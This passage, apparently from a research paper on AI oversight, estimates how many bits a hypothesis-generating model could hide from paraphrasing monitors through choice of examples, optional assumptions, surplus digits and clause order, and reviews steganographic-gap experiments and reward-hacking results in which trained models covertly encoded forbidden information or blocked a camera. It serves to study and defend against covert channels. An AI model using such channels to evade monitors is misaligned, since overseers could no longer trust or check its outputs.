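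Honest scientists choose different examples for ordinary reasons, and they don't have to justify the examples they leave out. One cites the lakes she has worked on, another cites the lakes with the longest records, and a third picks lakes from different climates to show that the claim holds widely.

A paraphraser can't replace one lake with another, for the same reason that it couldn't replace the patient in the earlier example of a drug that damages the liver. But the choice of example lakes hardly affects what the hypothesis predicts about a new lake, so most of the information that choice can carry has no bearing on its predictions.

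Theorizer had even more cases to choose from. The evidence for its tutoring law comes from four of the 54 available papers. There are 316,251 ways to choose four papers from 54, which is equivalent to 18.3 bits. That figure is too high, because most of the papers were poor candidates. A judge model found that nearly three-quarters of the papers it assessed did not study the effect. If that left 14 usable papers, there would be 1,001 possible selections, or 10 bits.

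Theorizer's selection was not the obvious one. The same judge model named studies of two systems, SimClass and Ruffle&Riley, as the direct experimental evidence for the law. Theorizer cited SimClass but not Ruffle&Riley, along with three less direct studies. This could easily be innocent, because Theorizer discards some of the extracted evidence at random when there is too much for the language model to read at once. But a reader who sees only the finished theory can't tell whether a study was left out at random or to encode a message.

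### Fineness of parameters

Suppose the records show that 42 mm of rain in a day sets off a bloom and that algae take over at 31 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, with each threshold known only to the nearest whole unit. The generator writes 42.17 mm and 31.38 micrograms. The two decimal digits in each number are more precise than the records support. Any of the 100 two-decimal values from 41.50 to 42.49 would fit the rainfall records equally well, and the same is true for phosphorus.

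Each surplus digit has ten possible values and can carry log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. Four surplus digits can carry about 13.3 bits, more than any of the other three choices in this example. Their capacity is also the easiest to increase, because a generator can always add another digit, while the number of lakes to cite or assumptions worth making is limited.

Surplus digits can start before the decimal point. If any threshold from 38 mm to 46 mm fits the records equally well, a threshold written to the hundredth of a millimetre has about 800 equally good values and can carry 9.6 bits. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of available values, which is the range that fits the data divided by the smallest step the generator can write.

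Scientists also differ in how many digits they report. Some round to the precision their measurements justify, some report whatever their software printed, and some keep extra digits so that rounding errors don't build up in later calculations. Two careful researchers could fit the same curve to the same records, and one could publish 42 and the other 42.17.

Paraphrasers have to leave numbers unchanged. Even the aggressive instructions in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* used "roughly 37%" as an example of a figure that the rewritten text must convey with the same degree of uncertainty. The paraphraser sometimes mistakenly rounded figures. To round correctly, it would have to know how precise the data were, and a hypothesis often doesn't include that information.

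The generator has much less freedom in a number it copies than in one it estimates. The tutoring theory reports that removing the simulated classmates from SimClass cut the length of students' contributions by 26.5% in one course and 45.2% in another. Anyone can check these figures against the original paper, so Theorizer could not have changed the digits without making a visible error. It could only have chosen whether to quote them exactly, round them or leave them out. The law itself gives no size for the increase in engagement, so it has no digits to vary.

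### Order of clauses

The lake hypothesis has five clauses: blooms follow heavy rain, phosphorus rises before a bloom, fertilised fields lose more phosphorus than woodland does, lakes with little farmland around them rarely bloom, and blooms fade when the phosphorus runs out. The clauses make sense in any of 5! = 120 orders, so the choice of order can carry log₂(120), or about 6.9, bits.

Any rule about the order of the clauses reduces the information that order can carry. If the clause about blooms fading has to come after the one about phosphorus rising, half the orders are ruled out, and the remaining 60 can carry 5.9 bits. If each clause explains the next and the writer always goes from cause to effect, only one order is possible, so the order carries no information.

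Writers who agree on all the facts still order them differently. An ecologist may begin with what happens in the water, and an agricultural adviser with what happens in the fields. Some writers put their strongest evidence first, and others build up to it.

Order is the only one of the four choices that a paraphraser can undo without changing what the hypothesis claims, and whether it does depends on its instructions. In the loan experiments, the mild instructions forbade changing the order of steps, while the aggressive ones allowed the paraphraser to reorder clauses where the order carried no meaning.

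Other researchers also accept reordering when a text is reworded. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) classifies moving a subordinate element to another position as a type of paraphrase. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting a text in the opposite structural style, which lets the model change the order of ideas as long as the meaning stays the same.

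But changing the order is not enough to erase the information in it. The instruction in that prompt is to reverse the overall organisation of the text. A paraphraser that took this literally and always put the last clause first would turn each of the 120 orders into a different one, so the receiver could read the clauses backwards and recover all 6.9 bits.

Light shuffling doesn't do much better. Suppose the paraphraser either keeps the original order of the five clauses or swaps one of the four neighbouring pairs, with all five outcomes equally likely. This adds log₂(5), or 2.3 bits, of uncertainty, so 4.6 of the original 6.9 bits survive. To remove all the information in the order, the paraphraser has to choose the new order without regard to the old one.

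A paraphraser could be built to remove information hidden in word order. *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (2020) describes a system that first picks a new arrangement of the words in a sentence and then writes a paraphrase that roughly follows it. Separating the two steps lets designers control the order. But the system's model picks arrangements that suit the particular sentence it receives, so the new order can still depend on the original. To remove the hidden information, a paraphraser would have to pick at random from all the arrangements that make sense.

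### Adding the counts

| Choice in the lake hypothesis | Alternatives | Most bits it can carry | After faithful paraphrasing with random clause order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six optional assumptions | 64 | 6.0 | Kept |
| Three of 20 lakes | 1,140 | 10.2 | Kept |
| Two surplus digits in each of two numbers | 10,000 | 13.3 | Kept |
| Order of five clauses | 120 | 6.9 | Removed |

If the choices are independent, the alternatives multiply. There are 64 × 1,140 × 10,000 × 120 versions of the hypothesis, or about 87.6 billion. The bits add, so the four choices together can carry about 36 bits, enough to spell any seven-letter string. A paraphraser that randomised the order of the clauses and kept everything else would leave about 29 bits.

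Four of the assumptions change what the hypothesis predicts, and they account for only 4 of the 36 bits of capacity. The other 32 come from assumptions that don't affect its predictions, the choice of examples, the order of clauses, and digits beyond the precision that the records can test.

The multiplication is valid only if every option remains available regardless of the generator's other choices. Suppose that eight of the 20 lakes have beds rich in phosphorus. A hypothesis that assumes the lake bed releases little phosphorus can't sensibly cite them. The generator can then choose from only 220 possible trios among the other 12 lakes, compared with 1,140 trios if it doesn't make that assumption. That makes 1,360 combinations instead of 2 × 1,140 = 2,280, so the two choices together can carry 10.4 bits instead of 11.2.

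The dependence can be much stronger. If the generator calculates the phosphorus threshold from the rainfall threshold with a fixed formula, anyone who knows the formula and the rainfall threshold can work out the phosphorus threshold. The digits of the phosphorus threshold then add no information, and the total falls by 6.6 bits.

Entropy follows the same rule. For two choices A and B,

H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B | A)

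where H(B | A) is the uncertainty about B that remains once the reader knows A. It equals H(B) if the choices are independent and is smaller if they are not. This makes the simple sum useful even to an overseer who has no idea how the choices are related, because dependence can lower the total but never raise it.

The sum is an upper limit only for the choices it includes. A theory from Theorizer also has a name and a description, which a generator could vary too. But reaching 36 bits requires all 87.6 billion versions to be equally likely, and a generator that usually cites the best-known lakes and rounds its numbers would normally convey far fewer.

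## How many bits can these choices carry?

If a generator used all 36 bits in the lake example, an ecologist who read a few dozen of its hypotheses would find them odd. Half would mention where the rain clouds formed, and hardly any two would cite the same three lakes. A generator that has to pass for one with no hidden message can use far fewer bits.

Here, an honest generator is one whose choices depend on the data and on chance but not on a secret. The limit on how much information a sender can pass depends on whether it can ignore the honest generator's probabilities for each choice, must match them exactly, or can depart from them slightly.

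### A sender that can ignore honest habits

Suppose overseers look at each hypothesis by itself. They accept it if it fits the data and a scientist would find it reasonable, and an ideal paraphraser then rewrites it. The receiver can recover the meaning class K and nothing else about the original, so what it learns about the secret M can't exceed the entropy of K. That entropy is highest when all the acceptable classes are equally likely. If there are N of them,

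I(M; T′) ≤ H(K) ≤ log₂ N

where T′ is the paraphrased text. A sender can reach this limit. With N equally likely secrets and a different meaning class for each, the receiver identifies the secret every time.

In the lake example, the limit is 29.4 bits after a paraphraser randomises the clause order. An overseer can use this limit without knowing the generator's habits, and even a rough count of the classes is useful because the logarithm grows slowly. If an ecologist would reject all but one in a thousand of the remaining versions, the limit would drop by only about 10 bits, to 19.5.

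### A sender that must match honest habits

A stricter overseer compares many hypotheses with a record of what an honest generator writes. A sender can pass every such statistical test, however much computing power the overseer has, only by producing each hypothesis exactly as often as the honest generator would. The cryptographer Christian Cachin called this perfect security in 1998.

Let P be the honest generator's distribution over meaning classes for a given set of data. A sender that matches P has no control over the entropy of K, so the limit becomes

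I(M; T′) ≤ H_P(K | data)

The right-hand side is the meaning entropy, which is the uncertainty, in bits, about which meaning class the generator will produce for those data. The data have to stay fixed. A generator that reads lake records writes about algae, and one that reads hospital records writes about disease, but anyone who has the data can predict that difference. Only the variation that remains when the data stay the same can carry a secret that the data don't already contain. (Estimating this entropy from samples is a separate problem.)

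Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a sender can reach this kind of limit. They modelled innocent traffic as a long sequence of symbols, each drawn independently from a known distribution, and required traffic with a hidden message to have exactly the same distribution. If the sender composes the whole sequence and the warden only reads it, the capacity per symbol equals the entropy of the source. If we treat the meaning class of each hypothesis as one symbol, the capacity per hypothesis is the meaning entropy.

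The capacity is lower if the sender has to start from an existing text and stay close to it. For a sequence of fair coin flips, a sender that may alter at most one flip in ten can hide 0.47 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit if it may choose every flip. Wang and Moulin doubted that senders often have complete freedom, because in many applications somebody else supplies the text, and natural texts have such complicated distributions that sampling enough of them is impractical. Neither obstacle applies to a theory generator, which writes the whole hypothesis and already samples from the distribution it has to match. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that hiding schemes built on language models can embed almost as many bits as the entropy of the response.

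That entropy is a long-run average, and a single hypothesis usually carries less. The scheme in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) approaches the entropy of its source only as the blocks of text get longer. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) describes the best case for a single text. An encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the message and the text, which is a joint distribution that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. Such an encoding carries the most information when the coupling has the lowest possible entropy.

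Suppose the secret is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and an honest generator mentions the effect of cold water in one hypothesis out of ten. The strongest link that keeps this overall rate is to mention the effect in 20% of hypotheses when the secret is yes and in none when it is no. The receiver then learns 0.11 bits per hypothesis on average, although the entropy of the choice to mention the effect is 0.47 bits. Usually the effect is not mentioned, and the receiver is left nearly as uncertain as before. A code that spread its message over many hypotheses could carry close to 0.47 bits in each.

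### The lake example with honest habits

Suppose an honest generator with the lake records makes the following choices independently. It includes each of the six optional assumptions one time in ten. Half the time it cites one of four standard sets of lakes, perhaps those with the longest records, picking evenly among the four. Otherwise it picks evenly among the other 1,136 sets. It uses the usual clause order nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other 119 orders.

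An assumption that appears one time in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the six together have 2.8 bits.

For the lakes, it helps to split the choice in two. Whether the set is a standard one is an even choice, worth 1 bit. Picking one of the four standard sets then takes 2 bits, and picking one of the other 1,136 takes 10.15 bits, and each happens half the time:

1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 10.15 = 7.1 bits

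The clause order works the same way. Whether it is the usual one has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one time in ten there is a further choice among 119 orders, worth 6.89 bits:

0.47 + 0.1 × 6.89 = 1.2 bits

How many bits the surplus digits can carry depends on how the generator computed them. If it used a standard fitting procedure, and anyone who runs that procedure on the same records gets 42.17 mm and 31.38 micrograms, the digits follow from the data and have no entropy. If nobody can reproduce the fit, perhaps because the generator didn't record its random starting point, the four digits can carry up to 13.3 bits. The limit is somewhat lower if an honest generator tends to produce round numbers.

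| Choice | Sender ignores habits (bits) | Sender matches habits (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Six optional assumptions | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Three of 20 lakes | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Order of five clauses | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Four surplus digits | 13.3 | 0, or up to 13.3 |
| Total | About 36 | About 11, or up to 24 |

Eleven bits are equivalent to a choice among about 2,100 equally likely hypotheses, and 24 bits to a choice among about 21 million. A paraphraser that randomises the clause order removes another 1.2 bits from either total.

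Strong habits reduce the capacity of some choices more than others. Clause order loses most of its capacity because the usual order is so common. The choice of lakes keeps more than two-thirds of its capacity, even though the generator cites a standard set half the time, because the other half of its choices range over more than a thousand sets. The choice of lakes accounts for most of the 11 bits, though an overseer who kept seeing the same four sets might think it was nearly fixed.

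The difference between 11 and 24 bits comes entirely from whether somebody else can repeat the calculation. Rinberg and colleagues use the same principle to defend against an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary responses. Their defence recomputes each response with the same random seed, the number that determines all the model's chance choices, so only small differences in hardware and arithmetic leave any doubt about what the model should have written. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the original amount. The text's entropy was unchanged for a reader without the seed, but it fell sharply for the verifier, who could predict nearly every word.

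### A sender that can deviate a little

Exact matching is a severe requirement, and an overseer with a limited number of hypotheses to study couldn't enforce it anyway. Cachin measured how far a sender departs from honest habits by the relative entropy between the two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · log₂(P(k) / Q(k))

Here P(k) is the probability that an honest generator produces meaning class k, and Q(k) is the probability that the sender does. The sum compares the two probabilities for each class, weighted by how often the honest generator produces that class. The relative entropy is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin called a scheme ε-secure if its relative entropy is less than a small number ε.

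This measure is useful because it limits how well any possible test can tell the sender's hypotheses from honest ones. A test reduces a hypothesis to a verdict, suspicious or not, and this can't increase relative entropy. If D(P‖Q) is close to zero, every test must therefore flag the sender's hypotheses at nearly the same rate as honest ones.

A sender that may deviate by up to ε can choose whichever permitted distribution has the most entropy:

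C(ε) = max H(Q), over all Q with D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

If ε is zero, Q must equal P, and the limit is the meaning entropy. At the other extreme, suppose the sender uses all N acceptable classes equally often, so that Q(k) = 1/N. Substituting this into Cachin's formula gives

D(P‖Q) = log₂ N − H(P)

An allowance this large lets the sender reach log₂ N, and a smaller one puts its capacity somewhere in between. The formula also lets the overseer interpret the gap between the other two limits. The wider the gap, the more a sender would have to stand out to gain the extra capacity from ignoring honest habits altogether.

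For example, an honest generator includes each of the six assumptions 10% of the time. The table gives the capacity if a sender includes each one more often, and the results of the single-hypothesis test that best distinguishes the sender's generator from the honest one.

| How often each assumption appears | Bits carried by all six | Relative entropy (bits) | Sender's hypotheses flagged | Honest hypotheses flagged |
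|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 0 | No test separates them | No test separates them |
| 15% | 3.7 | 0.09 | 62% | 47% |
| 20% | 4.3 | 0.32 | 74% | 47% |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.19 | 89% | 11% |

At 15% and 20%, the best test is to flag any hypothesis that includes at least one of the assumptions, but this would be useless in practice because it also flags nearly half of all honest hypotheses. At 50%, the overseer does better by flagging hypotheses with two or more of the assumptions. This catches most of the sender's hypotheses and rarely accuses an honest generator.

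Small deviations give the sender more extra capacity per unit of relative entropy than large ones. Raising the rate from 10% to 12.5% instead of 15% gives slightly more than half the extra capacity with little more than a quarter of the relative entropy. This is because capacity grows roughly in proportion to a small shift in habits, while relative entropy grows roughly with the square of that shift.

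The sender can also exploit some choices with less risk of detection than others. If it cites the standard sets of lakes 40% of the time instead of 50%, the capacity of that choice rises from 7.1 to 7.9 bits. The sender gains about as much by raising all six assumptions to 15%, but the relative entropy is then 0.09 bits instead of 0.03. The best test for the change in lakes would flag every non-standard set, and so would flag 60% of the sender's hypotheses and 50% of the honest ones. Overseers who want to detect departures from honest habits should therefore watch the cases more closely than the assumptions.

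All of this assumes that P is known. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of 25 years of research in that field, notes that practical steganography schemes are always imperfect because nobody knows the true distribution of digital media exactly. A theory generator has an advantage over someone who alters photographs, because it can sample directly from its own distribution. The overseer has to estimate P from outside.

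Relative entropy adds up over independent hypotheses, so a sender that writes many has to deviate less in each. The survey reports that the total payload of an imperfect scheme can grow only with the square root of the number of images if the sender is to avoid near-certain detection. For a theory generator, this limit would apply only to the extra bits gained by deviating from honest habits, while the bits available within those habits would keep growing in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

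### The semantic-entropy theorem

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) studies whether AI agents could coordinate secretly through messages that look innocent. A theorem in an appendix states that under an ideal paraphraser, the capacity of the hidden channel is at most the semantic entropy. Semantic entropy, another name for meaning entropy, is H(h(x)), where x is the prompt and h(x) is the model's distribution over meanings.

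The proof divides the model's work into two steps. Given x, the model first draws a meaning φ from h(x), and then draws a sentence σ that expresses φ. Motwani and colleagues assume that these two steps produce the same sentences with the same probabilities as the real model. A language model doesn't actually work this way, but the assumption is mild if each sentence has one meaning, because one could in principle sort the model's possible outputs by meaning and calculate the probability of each meaning and of each sentence given its meaning.

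The ideal paraphraser then replaces σ with another sentence, σ′. Capacity is the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output over all input distributions, so the quantity to bound is I(σ; σ′). Motwani and colleagues consider it clear that this can't exceed H(h(x)), because paraphrasing separates the wording of σ′ from that of σ.

The step they leave out is short. It needs a condition that Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, includes in the definition of an ideal paraphraser, which is that the output depends on the original message only through its meaning. This makes φ the only link between σ and σ′. Since no amount of processing can create information about the original,

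I(σ; σ′) ≤ I(φ; σ′) ≤ H(φ) = H(h(x))

The second inequality holds because nothing can reveal more about φ than the uncertainty there was about φ to begin with.

The problem is the phrase "over all input distributions". Capacity is a maximum over every distribution the sender could use, but h(x) is one particular distribution. Suppose an honest generator attributes wet grass to rain 90% of the time and to the sprinkler 10% of the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. A sender that can change these frequencies can choose each explanation half the time, and the ideal paraphraser preserves the full 1 bit. If H(h(x)) means the honest generator's entropy, the bound is false for such a sender. Taking the maximum over h as well would fix the bound, but the result would be log₂ N, the limit for a sender that ignores the honest generator's frequencies.

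The theorem does hold for a sender that must match the honest distribution exactly, because the maximum is then taken over only one distribution. Motwani and colleagues probably had this case in mind, since they focus on perfectly secure schemes when they discuss steganography with language models.

It also holds if h(x) describes the sender's own behaviour while sending, so that the entropy is that of the meanings the sender actually produces. That version is true for any sender but harder to apply. An overseer who measures the entropy of a trusted reference model, or of the generator before it acquired a code, has measured a different distribution, so the generator could exceed that figure without contradicting the proof.

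Motwani and colleagues add that no sender could reach the bound on average in practice, partly because sentences can be ambiguous. Their example is "she has wings", which could be a metaphor or a description of a bird. Ambiguity can lose information, but it can also let more through than the bound allows. Suppose a generator always expresses the same meaning, as either "Blooms follow heavy rain" or "Blooms come after heavy rain". If the paraphraser rewrites the first sentence to say that rain causes blooms and the second to say only that blooms come later, the choice of wording becomes a difference in meaning. One bit can then pass, although the generator's meaning entropy is zero. That paraphraser is not ideal when judged by the generator's intended meaning, but the overseer can't see that meaning, so it is safer to count meaning classes as the paraphraser draws them.

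### Hiding in meaning as a game

The limits so far assume a fixed paraphraser. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, instead analyze a game in which a hider tries to pass a message through the meaning of a sequence of symbols, and an attacker tries to destroy the message.

Every symbol belongs to one class of synonyms. The hider starts with an innocent sequence of meanings and changes some of them to carry the message. A fixed random rule then picks a symbol from the class for each meaning. The attacker sees these symbols and may alter them. The receiver then sorts the symbols it gets into classes and decodes the message. Each player has separate limits on how far it may change the symbols and the meanings. The hider commits to a strategy first, and the attacker responds with the most damaging attack its limits allow.

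Huo and Xiang proved that the capacity per symbol is

C = max min [ I(U; Y | Z) − I(U; S | Z) ]

with the maximum over the hider's strategies and the minimum over the attacker's. S is the original meaning, U is the signal the hider works with, Y is the meaning that reaches the receiver, and Z is whatever the hider and receiver share in advance. The first term is what the receiver learns about the signal. The second is the price of fitting the signal to content that already exists. A theory generator that composes its hypotheses from scratch doesn't have to pay this price. Whatever the attacker does, the capacity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes the receiver can distinguish, which agrees with the limit for a sender that ignores honest habits.

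An ideal paraphraser corresponds to an attacker that can swap synonyms but can't change meanings. This restriction protects the hidden message, as Huo and Xiang show with an example of two symbols that differ in meaning. An attacker that may alter half the symbols can make the output independent of the input, so the capacity is zero. If the same attacker also has to preserve every meaning, it can't alter anything, and the hider can send as much information as if there were no attacker.

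In their main comparison, Huo and Xiang showed that hiding information in broad meaning classes can't give a higher capacity than hiding it in individual symbols, if the attacker has the same powers in both cases and the receiver reads the output equally finely. A hider that can choose only among classes has a subset of the options open to one that can choose individual symbols, so its best option can't be better. Hiding in meaning therefore isn't better for the hider in general, even though meanings survive rewording.

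The result can reverse when the attacker's powers differ. Huo and Xiang illustrate this with three symbols, one of which appears 40% of the time, and merge the other two into one class. By their approximate calculation, if the attacker is strictly limited in changing meaning, merging lowers the capacity from 0.298 bits per symbol to between 0.187 and 0.266, with the largest loss when the two merged symbols are equally common. With neither merging nor that limit, the capacity is 0.211 bits. Huo and Xiang describe the net effect of merging and restraining the attacker as a loss for the hider, but in four of their five cases the merged figure is higher than 0.211, so restraining the attacker added more capacity than merging removed.

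If overseers decided that any two lakes with the same climate were interchangeable, a generator would have fewer distinct meanings to choose from, and the paraphraser could swap one such lake for another. When the paraphraser can make such swaps, broader classes of equivalent hypotheses can only reduce the capacity. But if overseers adopted the broader classes and the paraphraser still preserved every lake's name, the generator would keep all its choices.

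Hypotheses don't satisfy several of the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes a long sequence of symbols, each drawn independently from the same known distribution. A hypothesis is a single text whose parts constrain one another, as the assumption about phosphorus in the lake bed constrained which lakes the generator could cite. The next hypothesis may answer a different question with different data, so it isn't a second draw from the same source. Nobody knows the distribution, and retraining the generator can change it.

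The theorem also assumes an attacker who treats each symbol separately, whereas a paraphraser reads the whole text and may reword one clause because of another. It requires every symbol to belong to exactly one class, with boundaries that the hider and receiver both know, but the degrees of certainty between "almost certainly" and "may" have no such boundaries.

Dependence between symbols is the least serious of these problems. The scheme in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* allows each symbol to depend on a fixed number of earlier ones and still approaches the entropy of the source. The upper limits hold for any distribution, so they don't require independence. Huo and Xiang's argument about subsets of options doesn't depend on repeated symbols, but their exact capacity formula does, so an overseer can't use it to calculate how many bits a hypothesis can carry.

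## How is such a channel measured, and what have experiments found?

The limits in the previous section assume that somebody knows how an honest generator behaves. But an overseer testing a real generator has only its outputs, some of which may already carry a hidden message.

### Why there is no clean text to compare with

Traditional detectors of hidden messages learn from samples what innocent material looks like and flag whatever deviates from it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* explains why this fails for the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. An overseer could not collect innocent samples without already knowing which of the model's texts carry hidden information.

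Samples from another model don't solve the problem, because ordinary reasoning varies from model to model and changes with training. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, sometimes uses strange words in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is a harmless quirk or an attempt at a code. It is as easy to miss a hidden message as to mistake a quirk for one, because a text with a hidden message can look completely normal.

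An overseer of a theory generator might use hypotheses from an earlier version as the clean sample. But if the newer version cites different lakes, the reason may be that it has learned more about lakes, not that it is hiding information. Even if the sample really were clean, a sender would pass the comparison if its choices followed exactly the same pattern as those of a generator that hides nothing.

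### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose testing how a text affects its readers' answers. A hidden message is only worth sending if it helps the receiver do something, so it should improve the receiver's answers. They therefore give the same text to the suspected receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both answer a question to which the overseer knows the answer.

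The improvement that a text brings to a reader's answers is its usable information:

I(Z → Y) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

Here Z is the text, Y is the correct answer, and X is whatever else the reader sees. U is the best average score the reader can achieve, such as the percentage of correct answers. Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on the reader. A French text contains no usable information for someone who reads only English, though its mutual information with the answer may be high.

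The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

Δ = I_receiver(Z → Y) − I_sentinel(Z → Y)

Suppose a confidential survey has tested a lake for toxic algae, and overseers suspect that the generator's hypotheses reveal the result. Both readers guess the result correctly 50% of the time without a hypothesis. After reading one, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%, perhaps because the hypothesis openly mentions warm water, which makes toxic algae more likely. The usable information is 40 percentage points for the receiver and 10 for the sentinel, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's 40 gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so the sentinel missed three-quarters of what the receiver gained.

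For the test to work, the overseer must be able to show the same text to both readers and observe their answers without causing any damage. An estimator that only produces probabilities should meet both conditions. The hidden information must also affect the answers during the test, which is harder to guarantee because a receiver could store what it learned and use it months later.

The older statistical theory is a special case. Suppose the task is to tell whether a text carries a hidden message, half of the texts do, the receiver always knows which, and the sentinel has unlimited computing power. Anwar and colleagues prove that the normalised gap is then 1 − TV. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference that any test can achieve between the share of texts with a hidden message that it flags and the share of texts without one that it flags.

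In the lake example, honest hypotheses include each optional assumption 10% of the time. When a sender included each one 50% of the time, the best statistical test flagged 89% of its hypotheses and 11% of honest ones. The difference, 0.78, is the total variation distance, and the gap is 1 minus that distance, or 0.22. When the sender included each assumption 15% of the time, the best test flagged 62% of its hypotheses and 47% of honest ones, so the gap was 0.85. A sender that matches honest habits exactly has the maximum gap of 1, because statistical tests can't tell its hypotheses from honest ones.

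The result also depends on the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues tested models that kept track of a series of coin flips using code words for heads and tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that had none of the receiver's code words and 0.29 with one that had half of them. The gap also shrank when the sentinel had more time to reason, because it then worked out the code words more often.

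A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can produce a gap even when there is no code. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels of different abilities. If the gap persists with very capable ones, a code is a more likely explanation.

None of this measures capacity directly, because the size of the gap depends on how much the hidden bits affect the answer, as well as how many there are. A single bit can produce a large gap if it decides the answer, and irrelevant bits produce no gap however many the text carries. But a reader's accuracy puts a lower limit on the number of bits. If a yes-or-no secret has even odds and a reader identifies it with probability a, the text must carry at least 1 − H(a) bits about it, where H(a) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities a and 1 − a.

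### Six channels in loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues used this method to find out which signals survive paraphrasing. In their experiment, a language model summarised loan applications, and a reader decided from each summary whether to accept the applicant. The correct decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the model was not allowed to state in the summary. A reader that relied on the applicant's finances could be right only about 70% of the time.

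Researchers tested six ways for a summary to indicate nationality. Two were structural: capital or lower-case headings, and numbered or dashed lists. Two were syntactic: the word "employment" or "job", and active or passive sentences.

The other two were semantic. In one, the summary was either neutral or a sceptical memo with complaints about missing records that the application had never required. In the other, the summary contained either a favourable or an unfavourable interpretation of the same education and occupation.

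For each channel, the mild and aggressive paraphrasers each rewrote 1,000 summaries not used in training. The receiver had learned its channel from unparaphrased summaries and decoded the originals without error. Each gap in the table is the receiver's accuracy minus the sentinel's, in percentage points.

| What carried the signal | Receiver's accuracy after mild paraphrasing | Receiver's accuracy after aggressive paraphrasing | Gap in originals | Gap after mild | Gap after aggressive |
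|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 100% | 95% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading | 100% | 100% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

On the semantic channels, the receiver was right at least 95% of the time, which corresponds to at least 0.71 bits per summary if the two nationalities are equally common. The mild paraphraser reduced only the active-or-passive channel to chance. The aggressive one weakened the four wording-level channels much more, but the receiver's 74% accuracy on the lists still implies at least 0.17 bits per summary.

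The receiver's 38% accuracy for "employment" or "job" is worse than the 50% expected by chance, so its answers still depended on something in the text. If it had reversed every answer, it would have been right 62% of the time. The accuracies show only how much one fixed receiver lost, so more of the signal may have survived paraphrasing. A receiver trained on paraphrased summaries might have learned to use any remaining traces, and an estimator that always receives paraphrased text would be trained on such text.

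The negative gaps have a similar explanation. These receivers relied on the nationality signal, so when it disappeared they did worse than the sentinel, which used the finances. The gap is defined by comparing the best each reader could do, and the receiver could in principle have used the finances too.

Two of the gaps in the original summaries were larger than Anwar and colleagues expected. They had trained the sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries, and it was right on 68% of other ordinary summaries. But it accepted nearly everyone when given the summaries with coded headings, which were longer and more hedged than its training summaries. When they had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35.

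Rewriting didn't help with the sceptical memos. They contained both the hidden signal and made-up problems with the application. These problems misled the sentinel, but the receiver had learned to ignore them. Anwar and colleagues think the large gap in this case is real.

The aggressive paraphraser was effective against signals in the wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries overall and 24% of the "employment" or "job" summaries, which it rewrote most heavily. The same base model did the paraphrasing and judged the damage, so it may have missed errors that it was also prone to make.

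All six signals were planted, and each carried a single known fact. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that signals which arise spontaneously may be noisier and easier to disrupt. This concern applies more to signals in wording than to signals in meaning, because a paraphraser that preserves meaning will also preserve a noisy signal in it. However, a noisy signal carries fewer bits even before paraphrasing.

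They also point out that loan summaries leave a lot of room for semantic signals, and that other kinds of text may leave less. A scientific hypothesis leaves less room for a favourable or unfavourable slant, but a theory generator can choose its examples from 20 lakes, while a loan summariser has only one applicant to describe. The loan experiment can't show how well a receiver would read a signal in that choice of examples.

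### A content signal that training produced

A semantic signal can also arise without anyone designing it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the loan task on which Anwar and colleagues based theirs. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model that summarised a loan application and then made a decision, rewarding it for correct decisions. The model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the summary's general slant and the parts of the application it covered.

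Farquhar and colleagues treat this as multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns reward over several steps in a way its designers didn't intend. It happened in all their test environments under ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the model received feedback on each step. In another environment, an agent that took later rewards into account learned to block a camera's view, while one trained only on the immediate step did not.

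In the loan task, as with a generator and an estimator, one step writes a text and the next uses it to reach an answer. If training rewarded the generator whenever the estimator's final answer was right, the generator could pick up similar habits.

Anwar and colleagues trained a smaller model on a similar task, in which the tone of the summary carried the signal. It made the correct decision about 90% of the time, well above the 70% possible from the finances alone. They then compared it with a sentinel without this training, and both were right about 88% of the time when they had the summary.

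The summary improved the trained model's accuracy by 11 points. The normalised gap was −1.00, which implies that the summary improved the sentinel's accuracy by about twice as much. The sentinel had been less accurate without the summary, so it had more room to improve.

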